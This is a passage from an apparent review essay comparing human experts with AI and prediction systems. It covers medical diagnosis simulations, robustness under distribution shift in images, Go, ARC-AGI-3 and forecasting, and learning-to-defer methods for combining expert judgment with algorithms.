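Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the work. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The physician or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible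 one, because a missing result could reveal that the test was irrelevant.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another chooses tests to distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this sequential approach with existing medical models, which typically receive all the symptoms and results at once.

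According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked individually, so the study doesn't show how a team of specialists would have done.

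These differences are large, but neither side had access to information that the other lacked. Both could ask the same gatekeeper the same questions, and both received the answers as text. A physician could learn that the patient looked pale or winced when moving only by thinking to ask, and the AI could get physical examination findings without examining anyone. The study therefore does not test the value of what a doctor learns at the bedside.

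The MAI-DxO simulation weakens one common argument for the doctor's advantage. Doctors learn much of what they know beyond the chart by asking the patient, and in this study the AI was better at the combined task of choosing what to ask and interpreting the answers. If an AI can question patients equally well in a real clinic, the only information left to the doctor alone would be what patients don't report and tests don't record. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That study should be more informative than the simulation about how the AI compares with doctors when the patients are real.

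Another study in *Science* tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and at decisions about care. In one case, it read a patient's records and correctly suspected that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. Medical records include much of what clinicians have noticed, so some facts that began as private features were already part of x. A model that does well on such records may still depend on someone having examined the patient.

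### When does overruling pay?

Even an expert who is good at spotting broken legs can do harm by overruling an algorithm. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 cases contain a decisive private fact. The expert spots 16 of these and correctly overrules the algorithm. But the expert also sees something irrelevant in 5% of the other 980 cases and wrongly overrules it in 49 of them. If a wrong override costs as much as a right one gains, the expert makes things worse overall. In general, overruling pays only if

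p · s · G > (1 − p) · f · L

where p is the share of cases with a decisive private fact, s is the share of those that the expert spots, and f is the share of other cases in which the expert wrongly overrules the algorithm. G is the average gain from a right override and L the average loss from a wrong one. With the numbers above and G = L, the expert would need to keep f below about 1.6%. If the decisive fact occurred in 200 of 1,000 cases, the same expert would make 160 good overrides and 40 bad ones.

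Rarity is therefore a problem for the expert, and it may be hard to avoid, because institutions have good reason to record facts that are both common and predictive and give them to the algorithm. The facts left over will tend to be rare or only weakly related to the outcome. The bail court was an exception, because its officers noted aggravating factors in about 10% of cases and the algorithm did not use them.

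The relevance of extra information matters as much as its frequency. The hotline staff could easily tell what was relevant, because the facts they could check were ones the tool's designers had already chosen as inputs. Bail judges have to work out for themselves whether an out-of-state address matters, and many got it wrong.

Feedback ought to help with this, but bail judges get little of it. They never learn how the people they detained would have behaved, and when someone they released commits a new offence, the case usually goes to a different judge. That might explain why more experienced judges did no better. Stock analysts can check every forecast against the market, yet the AI still beat most of them, so regular feedback isn't enough. None of these studies varied how much feedback experts received, so we can only guess at its effect here.

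Because judges differ in skill, a court could let the best ones overrule the algorithm and make the others follow it, but it would have trouble identifying the best ones. Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between a judge's performance and their gender, race, political affiliation, law degree or past work as a prosecutor. The only characteristic that predicted performance was past work as a police officer, which made a judge 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group. The court would have to rely on each judge's results, but with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates for individuals were generally too imprecise.

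## Do people still cope better than models when the data change?

The bail, hiring and hotline studies mainly tested whether experts had useful facts that an algorithm lacked. Experts might also do better if people adapt more easily than models when the cases change. Most of the evidence for this is now out of date, although designers of systems that share work with people often assume it. The evidence was good a few years ago, at least for recognising objects, but the best models now match or beat people on distorted photographs and unfamiliar puzzle games, and they forecast world events about as well as professionals. The clearest remaining example of a human advantage comes from the board game Go, where programs far stronger than any person blundered in rare positions that amateurs can handle.

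To show that people outperform models after the data change, researchers need to test both on the same changed cases. Suppose a change in the data raises a model's error rate from 5% to 20% and a doctor's from 15% to 25%. The model still makes fewer errors on the new cases, although the doctor is more robust in the sense that their error rate rose by 10 points rather than 15. Researchers who tested only the model would have seen its error rate quadruple and might have recommended handing those cases to the doctor.

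### Distorted photographs

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that people were much better than neural networks at recognising objects in photographs that the researchers had distorted. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes this and similar earlier work as showing humans "vastly outperforming the best models".

Long practice doesn't seem to explain people's robustness, even though adults have spent decades looking at things through rain, fog and dirty windows. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared children of different ages with adults and networks, and found that young children were already about as robust as adults. The researchers also estimated how many images a child could have seen by a given age, because networks had become more robust mainly by training on ever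 larger collections of pictures.

That approach worked for the networks, though children don't need it. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 85,120 responses from 90 people on 17 sets of out-of-distribution images with the responses of models trained on a million to a billion images. On most of the sets, the best models exceeded "human feedforward performance", which is roughly what people can recognise in a brief glimpse. People might have done better with more time.

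People had trouble with the distorted images too. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data, treating each strength of each distortion as a separate condition. In 58 of 65 conditions, people's accuracy differed significantly from their accuracy on undistorted images. In 11 they did no better than they might have by guessing among the 16 possible answers.

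Xu and colleagues also point out that it is unclear what "out-of-distribution" means for a person, who has no fixed set of training data. They propose measuring the shift by how much it hurts people:

Δ = (average score on distorted images − average score on undistorted images) / (standard deviation of scores on undistorted images)

A person's score is the log-odds of their accuracy, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). If typical accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the average score falls from about 2.9 to 1.4, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 that makes Δ about −3. Models were typically more accurate than people on images that people found easy. People were often more accurate than models on heavily blurred images, which were hard for people but not impossible. Only four people took part in each condition, so each condition's result is rough, but the pattern suggests that an average over all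 distortion strengths can hide a range in which people do better.

Models may have improved on such tests because they cope better with unfamiliar images, or because blur and noise are no longer unfamiliar to them. Li and colleagues easily found blurred and noisy pictures in LAION, a huge collection of web images that developers use for training. They therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, and tested 58 models and 19 students on them. The students looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories.

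| Distortion | Best person against best model | One model's accuracy before training on the distortions | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (small tiles replaced by other pictures of similar colour) | About equal | 45% | 81% |
| Glitched (shifted strips and colours) | About equal | 70% | 97% |
| Vertical lines (image rebuilt from bent line segments) | About equal, with people ahead at the strongest setting | 51% | 94% |
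| Luminance checkerboard (squares made lighter or darker) | Model far ahead | 88% | 98% |
| Geometric shapes (drawn over the object) | Model far ahead | 64% | 90% |
| Stickers (patches of other images on top) | Model far ahead | 25% | 67% |

So the best models had improved on distortions they had probably not been trained on. However, this compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people, and people still beat most of the models on the mosaic and glitched images. The result also depends on the choice of distortions. Li and colleagues set the strengths so that either people or one particular vision model would be guessing at the highest level, and a different set of six distortions might have favoured people more. They also found that the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did poorly on the images, but developers have since replaced both several times, so this is weak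 evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026.

The last two columns of the table show the effect of training on labelled data from the new distribution. Li and colleagues took a large model that had learned from web images and trained it further on 336,000 photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy on distorted images rose by 10 to 43 points, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell by less than one. This training would probably have eliminated any lead that people had over the model on, say, the vertical lines. But the researchers could make as many labelled examples as they liked by running a program, whereas a hospital whose patients have changed has to wait for outcomes before it can label new cases.

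People and models also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement means that both are right about an image or both are wrong. κ is 1 if they fail on the same images, and 0 if their failures overlap no more than expected by chance. κ ranged from 0 to 0.4 between people and the various models. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of images right, and agree on 80%. Chance would give 68% agreement (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Only the person is right on 10% of the images, and only the model is right on another 10%. A perfect router would therefore get 90% right. People can be useful on shifted cases without being better at them overall, as long as the router can predict from the image which of the two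 is right.

### Familiar things in unfamiliar settings

A model that has learned to recognise chairs partly by the tables around them may miss a chair lying upside down in a bathtub, even in a sharp photograph. Researchers have built several image collections to test for this. ObjectNet contains household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places, and ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as sculptures.

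Training on web data also makes these tests harder to interpret. Li and colleagues cite work showing that image collections that differ in style from ordinary photographs overlap with the web data that models now train on. A model that recognises an upside-down chair may therefore have seen upside-down chairs before, rather than generalized. The difference is irrelevant to someone who only wants the chair recognised, but it matters for predicting how the model will handle other unusual images, which may not be on the web.

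*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests current vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, under what it calls natural adversarial scenarios. The tasks are naming objects, marking their outlines and answering questions about images. Such tests can find weaknesses in the models, but people have an advantage only if they do better on the same images. Few recent studies make that comparison, so it is unclear whether people still do better.

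Some collections also exaggerate people's lead because their makers kept only images that an earlier model had got wrong. The person and the model in the last example were equally accurate on the full set, but if we keep only the 20% of images that the model got wrong, the person scores 50% and the model 0%. A later model with different weaknesses would also do much better on this test than the first one, even if it were no better overall.

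### Rare positions in a game the program has mastered

A Go program can fail even when the rules and the look of the board stay the same. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it loses to amateurs. It won by steering the game towards positions where a large group of KataGo's stones forms a loop and is in danger of capture. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late. Other superhuman programs made the same mistake, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

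These positions are an example of covariate shift. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so it trains on the positions that two copies of KataGo tend to reach. The opponent produces a different mix of positions, but the good moves in each position stay the same. One would expect more training on the new positions to solve the problem.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that remedy and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already added hand-written examples of the dangerous positions to the training games, and the program stopped losing to the original opponent. But the researchers trained new opponents that found variations, and one won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added more examples, and another opponent won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. That version was examining 65,536 continuations before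 each move, about a thousand times as many as KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level.

For the second repair, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final program beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the original design was at fault. The new program reached professional level but had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy would play toward.

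Retraining failed here because the opponent could choose the new distribution. Each time the program learned one set of positions, the next attacker moved to another. To a human player, the variations look much alike and are about equally hard to defend against. Tseng and colleagues write that the defence is easy to explain to a novice. People seem to learn a general idea of when a group is in danger, whereas the program learned something that usually gives the same answer.

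This is strong evidence that a model can be superhuman on average and worse than an amateur in particular situations. It doesn't show how often such situations arise when nobody is looking for them. Patients don't choose their symptoms to fool a diagnostic model, although fraudsters do adapt to the software that screens them. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because an attacker can play any number of games against a frozen copy of a program, which is impossible with a person. People may have blind spots that a similar search would reveal. The newest program tested dates from May 2024, so these tests don't establish whether current Go programs have the same problem.

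### New problems

When every case is new, neither people nor models can rely on having seen something similar. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, is meant to create this situation. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

In spring 2026 people had an enormous lead. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by the foundation that runs the test, gave scores below 0.5% for two of the leading models of the time. A common failure was to understand the immediate effect of an action while forming a wrong theory of the game as a whole. By December, the results were very different:

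| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

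The two columns of scores differ in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The developer's tools also preserve its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions so that they still fit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the standard set-up. With both settings on, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. Part of the apparent inability to cope with new problems was therefore a lack of memory. People remember their earlier reasoning, so the second column seems the fairer comparison with them, while the first is better for comparing models from different companies.

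Even a perfect score would not mean much if the human standard were low. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. GPT-6 Astra, with the memory tools, used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The standard was originally the second-best human, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could then dominate a player's score. The median is less sensitive to luck but easier to beat. It also leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, so the typical participant did worse than the standard implies. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean that each person could.

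Smaller systems have also made progress. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on an open-source model that runs on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. So a system can adapt to a new problem within a session, much as a person would, without changes to the model's weights.

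ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Players can also try things and see the result immediately, which doctors and judges often cannot. The results refute the general claim that models can't handle novelty, but they don't show that models would beat experts in a profession whose conditions had just changed.

### Forecasting

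Forecasting is closer to that kind of work, because the questions concern real events that have not yet happened. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

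The difference had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals to one of about 6 points for the bots. This range excludes a gap as large as the one in 2025, but not a modest advantage for either side.

The answer depends largely on which people and which bots are compared. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best bots, trailing the professionals by 12 points. An organisation that could identify one of those four people in advance and hire them might still prefer them to any single bot.

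A second test gave a similar result in July. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Neither result shows who would adapt faster to a sudden break with the past, such as a war or a pandemic. Averages over many questions mix surprising events with ordinary ones, so they could hide a human advantage confined to the surprising ones.

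### Rare diseases

Medicine is where people most often appeal to experts' ability to handle unusual cases. The Microsoft study described earlier comes closest to testing this with recent models. Its AI system beat physicians by 47 points on difficult cases from a medical journal and by 33 points on more typical emergency cases. If doctors had a special ability to handle unusual cases, one would expect the system's lead to be smaller on the difficult ones, not larger.

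But journals tend to publish cases that puzzled doctors, which biases the comparison against doctors, just as a collection of a model's errors would bias it against the model. Published cases may also have been in the training data, so a disease that was new to the physician may not have been new to the AI. The study is good evidence against leaving all rare diseases to unaided physicians. It is weaker evidence about a hospital whose patients or equipment have changed since the model was trained. To test that, researchers would need to give doctors and a current model the same patients from a hospital or period that the training data did not cover. They could have done this with the sepsis alerts of April 2020, but did not.

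### When a model's failure is a reason to ask a person

A drop in a model's accuracy is a good reason to check its decisions, but whether to hand them to people depends on how accurate those people are on the same cases. Their accuracy may also have changed, though some simulated experiments on deferral assume that it stays the same after a shift. In the example at the start of this section, the model's error rate rose to 20%, while the doctor's rose from 15% to 25%. Deferring a hundred cases to the doctor would therefore add five errors, although someone who assumed the doctor's error rate was still 15% would expect it to remove five.

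The image studies suggest that such declines are normal, since people did measurably worse in most of the distorted conditions. It is much less certain how large the declines are for professionals in their own field, because most of the people in the image and game studies were students or members of the public, working under time limits or on tasks they had never seen. A radiologist who knows why a new scanner produces grainy images, and can spend ten minutes on each, might lose much less accuracy than a student who has two and a half seconds.

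The comparison also needs repeating when the model changes. In spring 2026, a company could have cited ARC-AGI-3 as a reason to give unfamiliar problems to people rather than models. By September, the same test supported giving problems of that kind to models. Not every weakness disappears this quickly, since nine rounds of training aimed at one weakness in the Go programs did not remove it.

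## How much of an expert's private knowledge can a prediction system use?

If an expert knows something useful that isn't in the record, a prediction system can try to use it by deferring whole cases to the expert, taking the expert's prediction as another input, or asking for the information itself. These designs can give very different results with the same expert.

Suppose 1,000 hypothetical patients have identical records x. Of these, 200 have a sign that only the doctor can see, and none of them fall ill. Of the other 800, 90% fall ill. The doctor always predicts "no illness" when the sign is present. When it is absent, the doctor predicts illness 70% of the time, whether or not the patient will fall ill.

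| | Doctor predicts illness | Doctor predicts no illness |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 0 patients | 200 patients, none of whom fall ill |
| Sign absent | 560 patients, of whom 504 fall ill | 240 patients, of whom 216 fall ill |

The algorithm has identical records for all 1,000 patients, and 72% of such patients fall ill, so its most accurate option is to predict illness for everyone. This is right 720 times, while the doctor is right 728 times (200 + 504 + 24). Someone who knew which patients had the sign, and predicted health for them and illness for everyone else, would be right 920 times.

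### Deferring the whole case

Mozannar and Sontag prove that the following rule makes the fewest errors when deferral is free. With h as the expert's prediction, defer a case if

P(h = y | x) ≥ the highest P(y | x) of any answer

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on cases with record x, and the right side is the model's. In the example, the expert's chance is 0.728 and the model's is 0.72, so the router should defer all 1,000 patients to the expert.

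To learn the rule, they treat "defer" as an extra answer that a classifier can give. The training data are past cases with the record, the outcome and the expert's prediction. For each case, the network gives a probability to every possible answer and to "defer", all adding up to 1, and training minimizes

loss = −log p(correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

Each training case raises the probability of the correct answer, and cases the expert got right also raise the probability of "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough network, the probability of each answer approaches P(y | x) / (1 + P(h = y | x)), and that of "defer" approaches P(h = y | x) / (1 + P(h = y | x)). Because the denominators are the same, choosing the largest output follows the ideal rule. In the example, the outputs would be 0.417 for illness, 0.162 for no illness and 0.421 for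 deferral. The doctor's lead over the algorithm would reach two standard errors only with about 27,000 such patients, so a router trained on fewer could easily learn the wrong choice.

Training the classifier and router together also lets a simple model specialize in the cases the expert finds hard. In 200 simulated problems, with models limited to straight boundaries between cases, this beat training them separately by 6.4 percentage points on average. But Mozannar and Sontag saw this gain only when they left the cases the expert got right out of the classifier's training. When they trained the classifier to fit every case, it did no better than the separately trained models.

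Better training cannot solve the main problem with deferral, which is that the router never sees z. It can use only the expert's average accuracy over the values of z that go with a given x:

P(h = y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(h = y | x, z) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.728

The doctor is always right about patients with the sign, and the algorithm is always wrong about them. For the rest, the doctor is right 66% of the time and the algorithm 90%. Deferring only the patients with the sign to the doctor would raise accuracy by 20 points, but the router has to defer all the patients, with and without the sign, or none. Deferring them all raises accuracy by 0.8 points.

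*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and a source of extra information to give that expert. The extra information could improve the doctor's 66%, but the system makes both choices from the original record, so it still couldn't pick out the patients with the sign.

### Using the expert's prediction as an input

Instead of accepting the doctor's answer, the system could learn what usually happens when the doctor gives it. When the doctor predicts illness, 90% of patients fall ill (504 of 560). When the doctor predicts no illness, 49% do (216 of 440). Using 90% and 49% as forecasts gives a much lower squared error than the algorithm's 72% for everyone:

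| Method | Accuracy of yes-or-no predictions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.72 | 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 |
| Doctor's yes-or-no answer, used as it stands | 0.728 | 1 − 0.728 = 0.272 |
| Forecast based on the doctor's answer | 0.728 | 0.56 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.491 × 0.509 = 0.1604 |
| Forecast with the sign known | 0.92 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072 |

Treating the doctor's report as an input improves the forecast, but its yes-or-no accuracy is no higher than with deferral unless, among patients with identical records, the doctor is wrong more often than right. For such a group of patients, a system that receives a yes-or-no report and must decide yes or no has only four options. It can follow the report, reverse it, or ignore it and either always decide yes or always decide no. Deferral already allows the system to follow or ignore the doctor, so treating the report as an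 input adds only the option of reversing it.

In the example, it is best to follow the doctor, but only by a small margin. The doctor predicts no illness for 200 patients who have the sign and, without good reason, for 240 who don't. Suppose the doctor were slightly more erratic and predicted illness for 65% of patients without the sign instead of 70%. Then 252 of the 480 patients predicted to stay well would fall ill. It would be best to ignore the doctor, so the decision would make no use of the doctor's knowledge, even though the doctor would still recognize the sign every time.

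An expert's report can convey more information when there are more than two possible answers. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with four possible labels, determined by two yes-or-no features, one that only the model has and one that only the expert has. Either party alone can narrow the label down to two and must then guess, so each is right half the time and no router can do better. A system with both features is always right. The expert's guess would be enough to replace the expert's feature, because the expert chooses between two of the labels when the feature is 0 and the other two when it is 1, so even a wrong guess reveals the feature.

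Pugnana and colleagues' method, "learning to ask", trains one model on x and another on x plus the expert's feedback, and consults the expert when the second model's expected improvement at that x is large enough. They tested it on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians. The task was to say whether the patient was healthy. With yes-or-no feedback, it did no better than deferral, and both barely beat the simulated expert alone. When the model instead received a probability for each of four conditions, it beat deferral by up to about 5%, with the expert consulted on 90% of cases.

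This suggests asking experts how sure they are, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. Each probability was the share of physicians who had reported the condition, so the model received the pooled opinion of at least three people. The deferral system received a single answer, drawn at random with those shares as the probabilities. Some or all of the gain may therefore have come from using more physicians' opinions. The physicians had also seen the same X-ray as the model, so the study doesn't test how well either method conveys a private feature.

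When the report is a number, the system can correct predictable errors in it. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. A router that has to use the forecast unchanged may decide it isn't worth paying for, although subtracting the usual error would make it valuable. In their method, the final prediction is

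M + Δ(M − m)

where M is the expert's answer, m is the system's own prediction, and Δ is a correction learned from earlier answers and outcomes. The correction can depend on how far apart the two predictions are.

The system has to learn the correction while deciding whom to consult. Early on, a useful expert can look bad because the correction is still poor, and if the system stops consulting that expert, it never gets the data to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues therefore make the system favour experts whose corrected answers might still turn out to be good. On four test streams, this led to a lower total cost, including errors and consultation fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. The method needs the true outcome after every case, even when the system consults nobody. A weather service gets all these outcomes, but a lender does not.

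### Groups that the available models cannot separate

The example was easy because all 1,000 patients had the same record. Real patients rarely match exactly, which limited the matched-pair test described earlier. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use larger groups. The patients in a group may have different records, but no model in some chosen class F can tell which of them are more likely to be ill. Formally, in each group S, every model f in F must satisfy

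|Cov(f(x), y)| ≤ α

for some small α. The class F might be eight existing X-ray classifiers, or all decision trees up to a certain depth. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the past cases into such groups.
2. In each group, fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's report alone.
3. For a new case, find its group from x and apply that group's formula to the expert's report.

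If the formula is a straight line, then in each group and for every f in F,

(squared error of the formula) + 4 · Cov(y, h)² ≤ (squared error of f) + 2α

This holds because models in F can hardly track the outcome in this group, so none of them can beat the group's average outcome by more than 2α. Fitting a line to the expert's report improves on that average by Cov(y, h)² / Var(h). A report between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the improvement is at least 4 · Cov(y, h)². For the 1,000 patients above, α is 0 and the covariance is 0.504 − 0.72 × 0.56 = 0.1008. The guaranteed gain is 0.0406, and the actual gain is 0.0412. If the expert's reports are unrelated to the outcome in some group, the fitted line is flat and the reports don't affect the system's predictions there.

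Alur and colleagues applied the idea to eight classifiers from the leaderboard of a public competition to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in X-rays. The test used 500 X-rays. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and three other radiologists were compared with the algorithms. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms classified the same 148 patients (29.6%) as having atelectasis. They were therefore wrong about every patient in this group who didn't have it, whereas the three radiologists ruled it out in 43%, 48% and 19% of those patients.

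The radiologists also missed some patients who had it, detecting 84%, 73% and 93% of true cases, while the algorithms detected all of them. Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group, based on the correlation between predictions and correct answers. That correlation is counted as zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer, as the algorithms did, so a radiologist needed only some ability to tell the patients apart to score higher.

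The radiologists look less impressive when we count correct answers. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The algorithms were right about 106 patients, and the three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, a hospital would do better following the algorithms than any of the radiologists. The radiologists' reports would still improve a forecast. On these patients, a line fitted to the first radiologist's reports would lower the squared error from about 0.203 to 0.187.

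The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private feature. Alur and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on what radiologists can add, since in practice they might know more about the patient. But the result holds only relative to those eight classifiers, and a newer one might distinguish some of the 148 patients without a radiologist's help.

In another of their tests, people's guesses did add information that the algorithm had missed. Participants looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm built to match or beat any decision tree up to five levels deep. Even so, the participants' guesses helped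 predict the outcome within every subset of photographs that the algorithm couldn't separate further. Participants may have noticed details missing from the 33 features, although a richer model of the same features might also have found some of what they added.

The gain can be small, as it was for the bleeding patients from the emergency room. With shallow decision trees as the class F, Alur and colleagues needed only 7 groups for these patients, compared with 669 under exact matching. The physicians' decisions to admit or discharge remained informative within the 7 groups, but adding these decisions to the forecast lowered its squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362 on 724 new patients, which was not a significant improvement.

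The groups were more useful for dividing up the work. For each group, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician. One policy left a single group to the physicians and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need admission, compared with 77.0% for the physicians. It also admitted 97.4% of the patients who did need admission, but the minimum in guidelines is 99%, so the policy may be too risky to use. The researchers also chose it from 2,187 possible policies using results from the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

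### Asking for what the algorithm is missing

Sometimes an expert's forecast is useless to an algorithm, even if it makes the best use of what the expert knows. Suppose a disease has two equally common variants and is treated with two equally common drugs, each of which works on only one variant. Doctors have prescribed the drugs without regard to the variant. The algorithm sees which drug each patient got, and another doctor knows only the variant. Both will correctly forecast a 50% chance of recovery for every patient, so neither learns anything from the other's forecast. If the doctor instead told the algorithm the variant, it could predict every recovery. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract version of this example.

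They also prove that two parties can often predict well by exchanging forecasts over several rounds, without revealing any features. One party makes a prediction, the other updates its own in response, and they repeat this. The final predictions can be as good as those of the best model in some class, such as linear models, that sees all the features. The main condition is that whenever a model with all the features can beat a constant forecast, a model with only one party's features must be able to beat it at least slightly. The drug example doesn't meet this condition.

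Each party must also use what it learns roughly as well as the best model of its own features would, for every combination of its own forecast and the other party's last forecast. A program can be designed to do that, but it is a demanding requirement for a doctor, and the theorems don't show how close real doctors come to meeting it.

A simpler approach is to change the question. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compare asking people for a forecast with asking how far the algorithm should adjust its own forecast to account for information that only they have. Suppose the outcome is y = x + z. A person who gives a direct forecast makes random errors both in using x and in judging z:

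direct forecast = x + z + (error about x) + (error about z)

private adjustment = z + (error about z)

The algorithm already knows the public information, x, so it can subtract x from a person's direct forecast, but the person's error about x remains. Asking the person how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast avoids that error. If the private information, z, and both of the person's errors each have a variance of 1, the best use of the direct forecast leaves a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the adjustment. If the person judges z perfectly, the figures are 0.5 and 0. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the adjustment's advantage grows with people's random errors about public information and shrinks with their errors about private information. Someone who is perfectly consistent does equally well with either question. Experiments with students and online workers supported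 these predictions.

In the example of the 1,000 patients, asking the doctor only about facts missing from the record could help a lot if their erratic predictions come from misreading the record. The doctor might then mention the sign when it's there and otherwise report nothing, and the squared error would fall from 0.1604 to 0.072. But the doctor has to know what the algorithm already takes into account. Otherwise they might adjust for something already in x, and the system would count it twice.

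A system could also ask a person for a fact and calculate how it changes the prediction. *Towards Integrating Personal Knowledge into Test-Time Predictions* (Lage, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) proposes this for people who know facts about their own lives but can't predict the outcome. It describes an invented patient, a transgender man whose medical record lists him as female. He takes testosterone, which raises haemoglobin, and a model flags him as at risk of a heart problem because his level is high for a woman. He hasn't mentioned the treatment because he doesn't know it matters, and the emergency doctors don't know about it. The system could correct the prediction by asking whether he takes testosterone, and he wouldn't need to understand the effect.

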